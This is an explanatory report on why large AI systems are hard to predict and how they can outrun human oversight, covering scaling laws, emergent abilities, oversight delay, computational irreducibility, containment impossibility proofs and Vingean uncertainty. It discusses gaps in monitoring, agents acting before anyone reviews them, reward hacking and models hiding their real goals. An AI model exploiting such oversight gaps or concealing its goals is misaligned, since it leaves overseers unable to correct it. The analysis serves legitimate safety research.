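# Why advanced AI systems are hard to predict, and how they can outrun human oversight

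## What it means to call an AI system unpredictable

An AI system is unpredictable to the extent that the people who build, use or regulate it cannot say beforehand what it will be able to do, how it will behave or what effects its use will have. Any complicated machine is somewhat unpredictable, but large AI models are harder to predict because no one ever writes out a full list of what they will be able to do. Developers choose a learning procedure and a body of data, run the procedure for weeks or months, and then test the resulting model to find out what it can do.

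### How developers make a large model

The AI systems in this report are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that start out random. In pretraining, the main phase of training, the developer runs enormous quantities of text through the network and has it predict the next piece at each point. An algorithm then works out how each parameter contributed to the error and adjusts it slightly to make the right answer more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, this phase uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. "Compute" means the amount of calculation used to train or run a model.

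Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The loss at that point is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, and the pretraining loss is the average over many such points. If the model gave the right word a probability of one half, the loss is 0.69, and if it gave one in a hundred, the loss is 4.6. The average doesn't separately measure skill at arithmetic, law or computer security. Researchers measure such skills with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as exam questions or programming problems.

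Programmers don't enter facts or skills at any point in this process. CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives an example in its explainer: the rule that the verb "bring" needs an object. Trained models follow this rule although nobody typed it in, and anyone who inspects a finished model still sees billions of random-looking numbers. CSET describes a new model's abilities as "discovered, not designed".

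After pretraining, developers train the model further on examples of good answers, human ratings of its output, and math or coding problems where a program can check the result. They also let the model use more compute when responding to a user, so that it writes out intermediate steps before answering. The *International AI Safety Report* attributes a growing share of recent progress to these later stages. This matters for prediction because the best-known forecasting tools describe pretraining.

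A model by itself only turns an input into an output. A developer makes it an agent by running it in a loop inside a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts. The model outputs an action, such as a web search or a computer command. The harness carries out the action and feeds the result back to the model, and this repeats until the agent reaches its goal or someone stops it. An agent can therefore change something in the world before anyone has read its output.

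The forecasting tools just mentioned are scaling laws. When researchers increase a model's size, data and compute together, the pretraining loss falls with surprising regularity, and a scaling law is a formula they fit to this trend. The simplest is a power law, L = a × C⁻ᵇ, where L is the loss, C is the compute, and a and b are constants estimated from smaller training runs. If b were 0.05, every tenfold increase in compute would cut the loss by about 11%, whatever the model's starting size. A developer can train a few small models, fit the formula and estimate the loss of a much larger one. The loss cannot keep falling this way forever, because some of what comes next in any text is random. Scaling laws have held across six orders of magnitude of model size, but the *International AI Safety Report* calls them "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees".

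### Four questions under one word

Someone who calls such a system unpredictable may have any of these questions in mind:

- Ability: what will the system be able to do when people use it well?
- Behaviour: what will it do in a given situation?
- Timing: when will systems reach a given level of ability?
- Effects: what will happen to society as people put them to use?

Answering one of these questions often does little to answer the others. For example, we may know what a system can do without knowing what it will do. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a discount that contradicted the airline's own policy. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) counts this among failures of alignment between a system and its owner's goals. The promise was a surprise even though nobody doubted that a chatbot could write one.

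*On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes predicting which abilities a model of a certain size will develop from predicting all the abilities such models could ever develop. It suggests that the full set could in principle be unbounded. If this conjecture is right, even an excellent forecast of the next model's abilities would leave unknown what later models could do.

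Predicting when a capability will appear also depends on factors unrelated to how networks learn. CSET points out that the size of the model a company will train next year is an economic question, while what a model of that size will be able to do is a scientific one. A forecaster could get the science exactly right and still miss the date by years because investors lost patience or a power station opened late.

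Effects are probably the hardest of the four to predict. CSET suggests that translating benchmark results into real-world impact may be harder than predicting the results themselves. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a study of experienced programmers who believed their AI tools were making them faster, when the tools of the time actually slowed them by 19% on complex tasks. They misjudged the effect on their own work even after using the tools, which is a reason to doubt predictions about a whole economy. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though the model had improved in line with the scaling laws.

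### Smooth loss, abrupt abilities

Much of the discussion of ability starts from a contrast that Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic drew in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). Loss falls smoothly and predictably with scale, but particular abilities need not improve in the same way.

Their clearest example is addition. Versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion parameters was right 8% of the time, and the version with 175 billion was right 80% of the time. Every version of DeepMind's model Gopher below 6 billion parameters scored under 30% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing earns 25%, while the full version, with 280 billion, scored 60%. A family of Google models that write programs went from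 solving 6% of problems to 13% when model size roughly doubled, after hardly improving over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

These jumps can occur while the loss curve stays smooth, because the loss is an average over all the training text. Three-digit sums are a tiny part of that text, so performance on them can change quickly while the average barely moves. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, where a single day is harder to predict than the average for a season. They offer the comparison as an intuition, and admit that it was unclear when and why a given ability jumps.

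The three examples are limited evidence, because each rests on a handful of model sizes. The GPT-3 model that scored 80% was thirteen times as large as the one that scored 8%, and no size in between was measured, so the curve may look steeper than it is. Later work has tested the contrast more rigorously, and some researchers attribute many of the apparent jumps, called emergent abilities, to scoring rules that give no credit for an almost correct answer. The 2022 paper is best read as stating a problem that others have since worked on.

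Ganguli and colleagues also observe that, even without sudden jumps, an ability can go unnoticed until somebody asks for it, because large models accept any input. To show this, they chose a use that they oppose, predicting whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. They took a public dataset of more than 7,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and gave language models the same short descriptions that earlier researchers had given to human volunteers. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time. COMPAS, the commercial risk score recorded in the dataset, was right 66% of the time. When the description stated the defendant's race, the model wrongly flagged Black defendants 2.21 times as often as white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS.

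Neither system is a good predictor, but a general text model came close to matching a tool built for the task, including its racial bias, even though nobody had intended the model for that use. The bias rose smoothly with model size, so anyone who had plotted the trend could have predicted it.

The company behind the game AI Dungeon had a related problem. It had adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found that with the right inputs they could get the game to discuss any subject they liked, because it still contained the whole general model.

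Because loss is predictable, a company can estimate how much a bigger training run will reduce it and use that estimate to justify the expense to investors. But the company cannot list in advance the abilities the new model will have. Ganguli and colleagues conclude that the predictability of loss drives rapid development, and that the unpredictability of specific abilities makes the consequences hard to foresee.

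### What nobody can know, and what nobody acted on

Calling a system unpredictable can mean that predicting it is impossible, or only that it is very difficult. For some programs, there is provably no faster way to learn the outcome than to run them, and for some questions about programs, no general procedure gives the right answer every time. More research will not remove these limits, but it is easy to apply them too broadly. CSET notes that some philosophers define emergence so that predicting the whole from its parts is impossible, but says that those definitions do not apply to neural networks, where such prediction is only very difficult.

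Most surprises from AI systems so far seem to come from things that people did not know yet. Loss was once unpredictable for this reason. Before researchers had measured scaling laws, building large models was what Ganguli and colleagues called "artisanal trial-and-error". Developers now calculate the loss before they pay to train a model. Some abilities could become predictable in the same way.

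In other cases, people knew the risk and did not act on it. Chin and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had correctly identified the risk that its rubber seals would fail in the cold, but managers under pressure to keep to a schedule launched it on a cold morning in 1986, and all the astronauts died. A better forecast would not have prevented the disaster, because the engineers' forecast was already good.

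In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a government learned of a risk late or only acted on it late. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench rules that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave the public exposed. A government that waited will tend to say afterwards that it did not know. This will sometimes be true, but in other cases the government will have had a fair idea of the risk and waited because it wanted to be surer.

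### Oversight as a loop

Overseers, whether an engineer on call or a ministry, work in a loop. They notice an event, understand what it is, decide what to do, act, and then check whether the action worked. Chin and colleagues, drawing on cybernetics and control theory, name three functions: sensing, decision-making and intervention. The military theorist John Boyd's version (observe, orient, decide, act) makes understanding a separate step, which seems justified. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it struck and killed her. The sensors had detected her in time, but this was of no use because the software failed to classify her correctly as a pedestrian or to predict her path.

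The time from an event to an effective human response is the oversight delay:

oversight delay = time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act

Suppose an agent starts deleting files it should have left alone. An alarm sounds after 10 minutes, an engineer takes 40 minutes to work out what is happening, a manager takes two hours to approve a shutdown, and the shutdown takes 5 minutes. The total delay is 175 minutes, and an alarm that sounded immediately would save only 10 of them. Overseers can shorten the decision by agreeing in advance that certain signals will trigger a shutdown without a meeting, but this works only for events that somebody foresaw. For a legislature, the same four steps can take years, a delay that scholars of regulation call institutional lag.

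One of the two ways the loop fails is that a change happens where no one is watching. It can then go unnoticed indefinitely, so the speed of the rest of the loop hardly matters. The reoffending experiment is a mild example, since anyone could have found the ability but no ordinary test checked for it. More testing helps only up to a point because, as CSET observes, an evaluation can generally show that a model has an ability but cannot show that it lacks one.

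A change may also be complete before overseers can detect and correct it. Chin and colleagues imagine a security guard who passes a door every three minutes, which leaves an intruder two and a half minutes unobserved. If forcing the door takes two minutes, the intruder can get in between passes, however alert the guard is.

Overseers who cannot react in time can still act in advance, based on a forecast. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies an accident-analysis method from safety engineering to AI, describes any controller much slower than the system it controls as being in this position. It adds that people may predict a complex, fast system poorly. So the faster a system acts, the more its overseers depend on predicting its behavior, which is difficult with large models.

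## Programs whose behaviour can be known only by running them

A prediction helps overseers only if they have it before the event. For some programs they can't get it much earlier, because working out the result takes about as much calculation as running the program. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls this property computational irreducibility.

Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science* (2002), treats any process that follows fixed rules as a computation in which each step takes some effort. Traditional theoretical science assumes that much of this effort is unnecessary. An astronomer can use a formula to calculate where an idealised planet will be in a thousand years without tracing the orbits in between. An irreducible process has no such formula, so a forecaster has to go through almost as many steps as the process itself.

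Irreducibility is a different obstacle from chaos. Forecasts of a chaotic system such as the weather fail because nobody can measure its starting state exactly, and small errors grow. Wolfram argues that even a forecaster who knows the rules and the starting state completely may still have to compute every step. An AI developer is in a similar position, with an exact copy of every parameter but no quick way to work out what the model will do.

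### Rule 90 and Rule 30

Wolfram's main examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is an endless row of cells, each black or white, with a rule that produces the next row. A cell's new colour depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and a rule assigns a new colour to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255.

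Under Rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. Under Rule 30, a cell copies its left neighbour if the cell itself and its right neighbour were both white, and otherwise takes the opposite of its left neighbour's colour. Here are the first rows of each, starting from one black cell (1 is black, a dot is white):

```
row     Rule 90       Rule 30
 0      ....1....     ....1....
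 1      ...1.1...     ...111...
 2      ..1...1..     ..11..1..
 3      .1.1.1.1.     .11.1111.
 4      1.......1     11..1...1
```

Rule 90's pattern can be worked out without running the rule. It matches Pascal's triangle, where each number is the sum of the two above it, with the odd numbers coloured black and the even ones white. Row 4 of the triangle is 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, so only its two end cells are black. Wolfram Science's note *Pascal's triangle and rule 90* gives the number of black cells in row t as 2 raised to the number of 1s in the binary form of t. One million in binary has twenty digits, seven of them 1s, so row one million contains 2⁷ = 128 black cells. The kth entry of row t, counting from zero, is black exactly when every 1 in the binary form of k lines up with a 1 in the binary form of t. The colour of any cell in row one million can therefore be found by comparing twenty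 pairs of digits, without computing the million rows before it.

Nobody has found anything comparable for the central column of Rule 30, which begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Finding its nth cell directly takes about n² updates, or a trillion for the millionth cell. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019), Wolfram offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about this column: whether it ever starts repeating, whether 1s and 0s occur equally often in the long run, and whether finding the nth cell always takes effort that grows at least in proportion to n.

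These questions were still open in September 2026. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) proves that the column can't settle on a single colour, but doesn't rule out a longer repeating cycle. The equivalent statement is false for Rule 90, where starting with one black cell on each side of the centre keeps the centre white forever. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) rules out some very simple shortcuts. It shows that a device that reads the binary digits of n, last digit first, and then outputs the colour of the nth cell would need at least 8,191 internal states. That is few by a computer's standards, so the result is far from showing that no shortcut exists.

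Rule 30 also has some order. Rowland proved in *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30* (2006) that the diagonals on its right side repeat. Part of the starting pattern therefore reappears at row 2ⁿ, as it does under Rule 90, but the matching stretch grows only roughly in proportion to n, whereas under Rule 90 it grows exponentially.

So the best-known example of irreducibility is a conjecture, but there are good reasons to think that some computations have no large shortcut. Certain systems are universal, meaning that with the right starting state they can imitate any computer. Wolfram reasons that a universal system can imitate any device built to predict it, so a device that always outran the universal system would have to outrun itself. This argument is only a sketch, because imitation also takes time. The time hierarchy theorem, a standard result from the 1960s, makes the idea rigorous by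 showing that with more time, computers can solve problems that no program can solve in substantially less. The proof uses problems constructed for the purpose, and nobody has proved Wolfram's much broader belief that irreducibility is common wherever behaviour looks complex.

### Questions about what a program will ever do

We can find out what an irreducible program will have done after a million steps by running it for a million steps. But running it may not tell us whether it will ever do something, such as whether a cellular automaton's pattern will eventually die out. In one of Wolfram's examples, 36 steps settle the question, but a pattern that is still growing after a billion steps might die out later.

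The classic question of this type, known as the halting problem, is whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved in 1936 that no general procedure can answer it.

Suppose a program H could always correctly predict whether a given program would stop on a given input. We could then build another program, D, that takes the text of any program P and uses H to predict whether P would stop if it received its own text as input. If H predicts that P would stop, D goes into an endless loop. If H predicts that P would run forever, D stops. When D receives its own text, it therefore stops if H predicts that it will run forever, and runs forever if H predicts that it will stop. H is wrong in both cases, so no such program can exist.

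In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice generalised this to properties of what a program computes. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. For example, no procedure can tell for every program whether it accepts exactly one password. Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its number of lines, which is easy to count.

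### From halting to harm

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) applied this reasoning to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than the most gifted people. They imagined a checker, Harm(R, D), that takes any program R and its input D and always correctly determines whether running R on D would harm humans.

The proof uses a program called HaltHarm, which first runs another program T on an input I, isolated from the outside world so that this step can't hurt anyone. If T finishes, HaltHarm then runs an instruction, HarmHumans(), that hurts people. HaltHarm is therefore harmful exactly when T halts on I. Anyone with a working Harm checker could apply it to HaltHarm and learn whether T halts on I, for any T and I. Since the halting problem is undecidable, the checker can't exist.

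To extend this to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve every instance of the containment problem. The headline of the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, goes well beyond that conclusion. The paper allows for approximate checkers with an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate".

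Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge objected a month later. Their *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs, while engineers want to know about particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement.

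The busy beaver problem, which Alfonseca and colleagues cite to show how hard prediction is, also supports CSER's point. A busy beaver is the Turing machine (a very simple abstract computer) that writes the most symbols before halting, among all machines with the same number of internal states. In 2021, the five-state record-holder was a machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, but researchers had not yet been able to prove that about 40 other machines run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge completed the proof that the record-holder is the five-state busy beaver. People managed this even though no general procedure can identify the busy beaver for every number of states. One six-state machine halts only after more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps, which is too many for any computer to run one at a time. Researchers know that it halts because they found shortcuts.

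The theorem also sets a stricter standard for a checker than an overseer needs. Alfonseca and colleagues require successful control to block every harmful program and allow every harmless one. An overseer could instead use a checker that approves only programs it can prove safe and rejects all others, including many harmless ones. The theorem does not rule this out. Formal verification works in much this way. Engineers prove mathematically that a program meets a specification, and they can write the program so that the proof is possible. CSER mentions a verified operating system as an example, and Alfonseca and colleagues mention train scheduling.

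The two groups disagree about whether a useful AI could be restricted enough for this to work. Alfonseca and colleagues think it couldn't, because a machine that helps with epidemics or climate change must deal with the world in all its complexity. CSER replies that designers could build an AI that doesn't execute arbitrary subroutines. It also notes that a person with pencil and paper could carry out any program by hand, and we don't call people unpredictable in principle for that reason. CSER's logic is sound, but many developers have since built agents that write and run their own code. Large neural networks are also very unlike the programs that engineers design to be provably correct, and nobody has a mathematical definition of harm to use in such a proof.

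Overseers can also block some actions without predicting them. A harness could run HaltHarm and block the call to HarmHumans() without knowing whether T halts, just as it can deny an agent permission to delete files. This works when the harmful act is easy to recognise, but much less well when the harm comes from a series of actions that each look harmless.

### Which AI systems the theorems cover

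A single pass through a neural network always ends, because it consists of a fixed number of multiplications and additions. A language model repeats the pass for each piece of text it writes, and developers normally cap the length of the output. The halting problem therefore doesn't arise, and anyone can find out what the model does with a given input by running it.

The theorems apply to agents with no fixed limit on running time or memory. Strictly speaking, no real agent fits this description, because every computer has finite memory. A machine with n bits of memory has 2ⁿ possible states, so it must stop or start repeating itself within 2ⁿ steps, which makes its behaviour decidable in principle.

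In practice it helps very little. Wolfram also ran Rule 30 on a closed ring of n cells, where it has to repeat eventually, and found that the period was roughly 2 to the power 0.63n for the sizes he tried. If the trend continued, a ring of 100 cells would take about nine quintillion steps to repeat. Questions about all of a model's possible inputs have the same problem. Although a tester could check any single input, a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 pieces of text has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of 1,000 pieces each, which is far too many to check.

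Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, distinguish limits on deduction, which include Rice's theorem, from intractability, where a solution exists but takes more memory or computing power than anyone has. For the AI systems that people use now, intractability seems the more serious limit. Brcic and Yampolskiy also conclude that the limits on deduction rule out 100% guarantees of security. That is true of a method meant to cover every program, but a proof about a particular program can still give a guarantee, as long as its assumptions hold. (Yampolskiy's own argument about systems more capable than their observers is a separate one.)

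Even when we can't predict exactly what a program will do, rougher predictions may be easy. Wolfram counted 500,025,038 black cells among the first billion in Rule 30's central column, or about half. MathWorld's *Rule 30*, an entry in an online mathematics encyclopedia, notes that the number of black cells in row n stays close to n. Without computing row one million, we can therefore estimate that it has about a million black cells, but we can't tell which cells are black.

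If a fair coin decides the colour of every starting cell, each later cell is black with a probability of exactly one half. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) includes this as a theorem. The printed proof relies on a lemma that is false as stated, but the theorem is correct. Flipping the leftmost starting cell that can affect a later cell always flips that later cell, and a fair coin toss, independent of the others, decides that starting cell's colour.

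Pretraining loss is also an average, and forecasts of it are similarly rough but useful. An overseer who wants to know whether an agent will delete a particular database tonight needs an exact prediction about a single case instead.

### A claimed link between undecidability and agency

The theorems would matter far more for AI if every autonomous agent were undecidable. Azadi (2025) claims to prove this in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, a single-author preprint. Azadi calls a system autonomous if it has an internal state that its surroundings don't fully determine, generates actions partly from that state, and can both read and change its environment. Azadi's first theorem is that any such system must be universal if it aims to achieve arbitrary goals.

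The proof doesn't establish this, because it maps the parts of a universal computer onto an agent, which shows at most that someone could build a universal agent. A thermostat with a timer seems to meet all three conditions for autonomy, and its behaviour is easy to predict. The proof relies mainly on the phrase "arbitrary goals", because simulating a universal computer is one possible goal, and an agent that can achieve it is universal by assumption.

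Azadi's definition of irreducibility also has a problem. It requires the shortest program that produces the output from the input to be about as long as the number of steps the process takes. But "run Rule 30 for a million steps" is a very short description of row one million. Every deterministic program has a short description of this kind, so no process with fixed rules, including Rule 30, can satisfy the definition if it runs for long enough.

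Azadi's later theorem, which is meant to derive irreducibility from undecidability, has a gap in its proof. Azadi argues that a fast way to predict each step would help to decide an undecidable question. But deciding that question also requires a procedure that confirms when an event will never happen, and the paper doesn't supply one. Knowing quickly what happens at step one million doesn't tell us whether the event will ever happen.

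Azadi also holds that AI systems cannot have genuine agency, so on that view the paper's main result doesn't apply to them. The argument holds only for an agent that can run any program with unlimited time and memory, which is subject to the halting problem. That follows directly from work done in the 1930s, and Azadi gives no good reason to extend it to agents in general.

### What a trial run can and cannot replace

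If a system is irreducible, overseers have only one general way to learn what it will do: run it and watch. Wolfram notes that this is always possible. It works perfectly for Rule 30, because a second run from the same starting row gives exactly the same pattern. A language model on its own is nearly as easy to copy, since the same parameters, input and random numbers should produce the same output.

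An agent's behaviour also depends on its environment. Suppose a company tests an agent on a copy of last month's mailbox to learn how it will handle customers' email. Next month's customers will write different things, depending partly on the agent's replies, and some of the correspondents may be agents too. For an exact forecast, the company would need a copy of its customers and of everything that influences them. Alfonseca and colleagues raise this difficulty for a superintelligence, whose input they describe as potentially as complex as the state of the world, but it already applies to an agent that answers email.

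A trial also takes time. If an agent's work has no shortcut, a faithful rehearsal of a week-long task takes a week on the same hardware, and by then the real situation has changed. Overseers will be tempted to use shorter trials, which can mislead them. For example, Wolfram found a cellular automaton with four colours whose central column looks quite random for its first 200 steps, but after 251 steps it settles on a single colour and keeps it for at least a million more steps.

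Trials are better at estimating how often something goes wrong. If 1,000 independent trial runs include no harmful action, a tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3% per run. For a company that starts a million runs a day, that could mean almost 3,000 harmful runs daily. More trials without a harmful action would lower this limit, but the calculation assumes that real tasks resemble the trial tasks, which becomes less true as people find new uses for the agent.

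## Predicting a system more capable than its observer

The limits in the last section apply to every forecaster because they come from the amount of calculation a forecast takes. Another argument depends on the forecaster's ability. If a system is better than its overseers at some task, they can't work out in their heads exactly what it will do, since anyone who could would be just as good at the task. This narrow argument is sound, but some writers have drawn much broader conclusions from it.

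### Vinge's problem

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge encountered this problem when he wanted to follow one of his early stories with another about the first human being with amplified intelligence. He tried to write something similar, and according to his account, quoted in *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI alignment reference website Arbital, the magazine editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can tell readers that a character is a genius, but still has to come up with the character's ideas.

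Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, extended the point to forecasting. He expected machines of greater than human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and thought their arrival would be a point where "our models must be discarded". *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes two people who thought this went too far. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that if several such machines competed, we could use economic reasoning to predict some of what they did, and that we could predict much more if we knew the values their creators had given them. Michael Nielsen pointed out that the laws of physics would still rule out many futures.

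Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has defended a narrower claim, which he named after Vinge. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in any domain too complicated for perfect play. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's every move could play just as well. None of its programmers could have beaten Kasparov, so they couldn't have predicted all its moves. The principle doesn't apply to noughts and crosses, because a person who knows the basic strategy plays perfectly.

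Deep Blue's programmers did know that it would try to win and that it was good at winning. Yudkowsky uses the term Vingean uncertainty for an observer becoming less sure of an agent's actions and more sure of their result. His example in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) is a friend driving him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can predict that they will reach the airport without being able to predict any of the turns.

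### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy tried to turn the idea into an impossibility result. He claims that people can't "precisely and consistently" predict which actions a smarter-than-human system will take, even if they know its final goals. His proof is a short argument by contradiction:

1. By definition, a superintelligence is smarter than any person.
2. Suppose that some person can accurately predict its decisions.
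3. That person could then make the same decisions.
4. This would make the person as smart as the superintelligence.
5. Step 4 contradicts the definition, so no such person exists.

The fourth step works only if the person can predict every decision. The proof can therefore show at most that everyone would get at least one decision wrong, and a person could still get 99 out of 100 right. Some decisions take no special ability to predict. If a chess player has only one legal move, a beginner who knows the rules can predict it.

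The proof also doesn't account for tools and time. An engineer with a copy of Deep Blue can run it to find out its next move without becoming any better at chess, so Arbital limits the claim to predictions made without a machine's help. Time matters because a machine could be superhuman just by thinking faster. Vinge called this "weak superhumanity", and a patient person could in principle retrace such a machine's reasoning. He thought strong superhumanity would involve more than speed, and doubted that a dog's mind would reach any human insight even after the equivalent of a thousand years.

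Another weakness of the proof is that it treats "smarter" as a position on a single scale. Someone who could match all of Deep Blue's moves would be its equal at chess, but not necessarily at anything else. Brcic and Yampolskiy, in their survey of impossibility results, mark the proof as not rigorous and add the query "definition of superhuman?" A system less capable than a person can also be unpredictable if it searches among options that people tend to overlook, as Yudkowsky (2015) notes in *Cognitive uncontainability*.

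Yampolskiy concedes that his result doesn't rule out statistical predictions that are better than random. He compares them to predictions about ordinary physical processes, which we can make without following each atom. The later survey goes further. It accepts that the proof leaves room for imperfect but sufficiently precise predictions, and raises the question of how much predictability is enough. That question matters far more to overseers than whether perfect prediction is possible, and the proof doesn't help answer it.

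The 2019 paper's conclusion that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible doesn't follow, because an overseer can sometimes know that a system is safe without knowing what it will do. In Yudkowsky's example, a novice can't predict a chess program's moves but knows that it won't reach out and knock over the board. If every action open to a system is harmless, the overseer doesn't need to predict which one it will take. But useful systems are hard to restrict this tightly, for the reasons in the last section. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy argues that partial safety isn't good enough when human extinction is possible. This is a judgement about how much risk to accept, and people can disagree with it whatever they think of the proof.

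### Forecasting the winner and the moves

Chess ratings make it possible to put numbers on Vingean uncertainty. The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, rates players from their past results. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. Equal players each have an expected score of 0.5. With a 400-point advantage the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, and with 800 points it gives 0.99. Over a match the forecast becomes more certain still. If a 0.91 expected score came entirely from wins, with no draws, the stronger player would win a ten-game match about 99.9% of the time. An observer can work all this out without knowing how to play chess.

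The stronger player's moves are much harder to forecast. Even if the weaker player could guess each one with 90% accuracy, the chance of guessing all 40 moves of a game would be only 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. The four or so wrong guesses would also tend to be on the important moves, because the stronger player wins by finding good moves that the weaker player wouldn't have chosen. An overseer who predicts most of an AI system's actions could therefore still miss the few that matter.

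AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself, seems to fit this pattern. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) reports that its play mostly agreed with human theory, even though it could easily beat any human player. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) gave four grandmasters puzzles from positions where AlphaZero's move was hard to find. The grandmasters picked that move 0%, 25%, 33% and 38% of the time. After they studied AlphaZero's solutions to some of the puzzles, their scores rose to between 42% and 58%. Because the researchers chose difficult positions, these figures don't show how predictable AlphaZero is in general, and four players are too few to measure the benefit of the teaching precisely.

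An observer can have a probability for every possible move and still not know everything about the chess game ahead. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Before each turn, you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue then picks a move at random using your probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but you should expect a much harder game against Deep Blue. When Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something you missed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

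In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the board game go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game surprised expert commentators, some of whom thought it was a mistake, but AlphaGo went on to win. Anyone who already knew how strong the program was had good reason to suspect that they had misjudged the move. The weaker side can also surprise the stronger one and win, as Lee did in the fourth game after playing a move that AlphaGo had rated as unlikely.

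### Being wrong about the goal

The Elo forecast assumes that both players want to win. Suppose the stronger player has secretly taken a bribe to lose. An observer who doesn't know this will expect strong moves and a score of 0.91, but the player will make convincing mistakes and score close to zero. Both forecasts are wrong because the observer has mistaken the player's goal, and the player's skill makes the deception harder to spot.

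Yudkowsky says his airport prediction depends on the driver, a friend who must want him to catch the flight, know the city and plan well enough to get there. A kidnapper with the same skills who posed as a friend would inspire the same confidence, at least until the car left the expected route. Predictions about a system as simple as a thermostat can fail in the same way. One reader of *Belief in Intelligence* commented that we can predict a room's temperature from the thermostat setting without knowing when the heating will come on. If we have misread the setting, we will get the temperature wrong.

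Overseers have serious trouble predicting a large model because they can't look up its goal the way they can read the setting on a thermostat. Developers know what they rewarded during training, but a model can learn to earn the reward in a way they didn't intend, which is called reward hacking. They can also study its past behaviour, but this won't show which goal it has if two different goals would have led to the same behaviour in every test so far. Bostrom suggests that we could predict a superintelligence from its creators' values, but this assumes that the creators succeed in passing those values on.

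Some models may have no stable goal. Air Canada's chatbot promised a discount that the airline didn't offer, and it is hard to see what goal would explain that. Vingean reasoning adds very little about such a system, so overseers have to rely on how often it has made similar errors before.

Even someone who is right about a system's goal may not know whether it will reach that goal safely. Chess players care mostly about the result, but the passenger also cares whether the driver runs red lights on the way to the airport. Yampolskiy points out that there are endless ways to reach any desirable state of the world, and that most of them are unsafe or have bad side effects. This is probably the most useful part of his argument, and it doesn't depend on the proof.

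We can make a few predictions about an agent without knowing its goal. Arbital gives the example of finding superconducting cables in a giant alien machine. We could guess that the cables carried electricity efficiently, even if we had no idea what the electricity was for. Similarly, we might expect a capable agent to seek energy or money, because these are useful for almost any purpose. Overseers could learn of a general danger from such a prediction, but not what the agent would do or when.

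### Checking a proposed action

Overseers don't need to foresee an action if the system has to propose it and wait for approval. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some work, but confirming that 89 × 97 is correct takes only a moment. The grandmasters in the AlphaZero study could generally see the point of its moves once they were shown them, even though they had failed to find many of those moves themselves. This is encouraging, but Schut and colleagues had deliberately selected ideas that another neural network could learn, and AlphaZero wasn't trying to mislead anyone.

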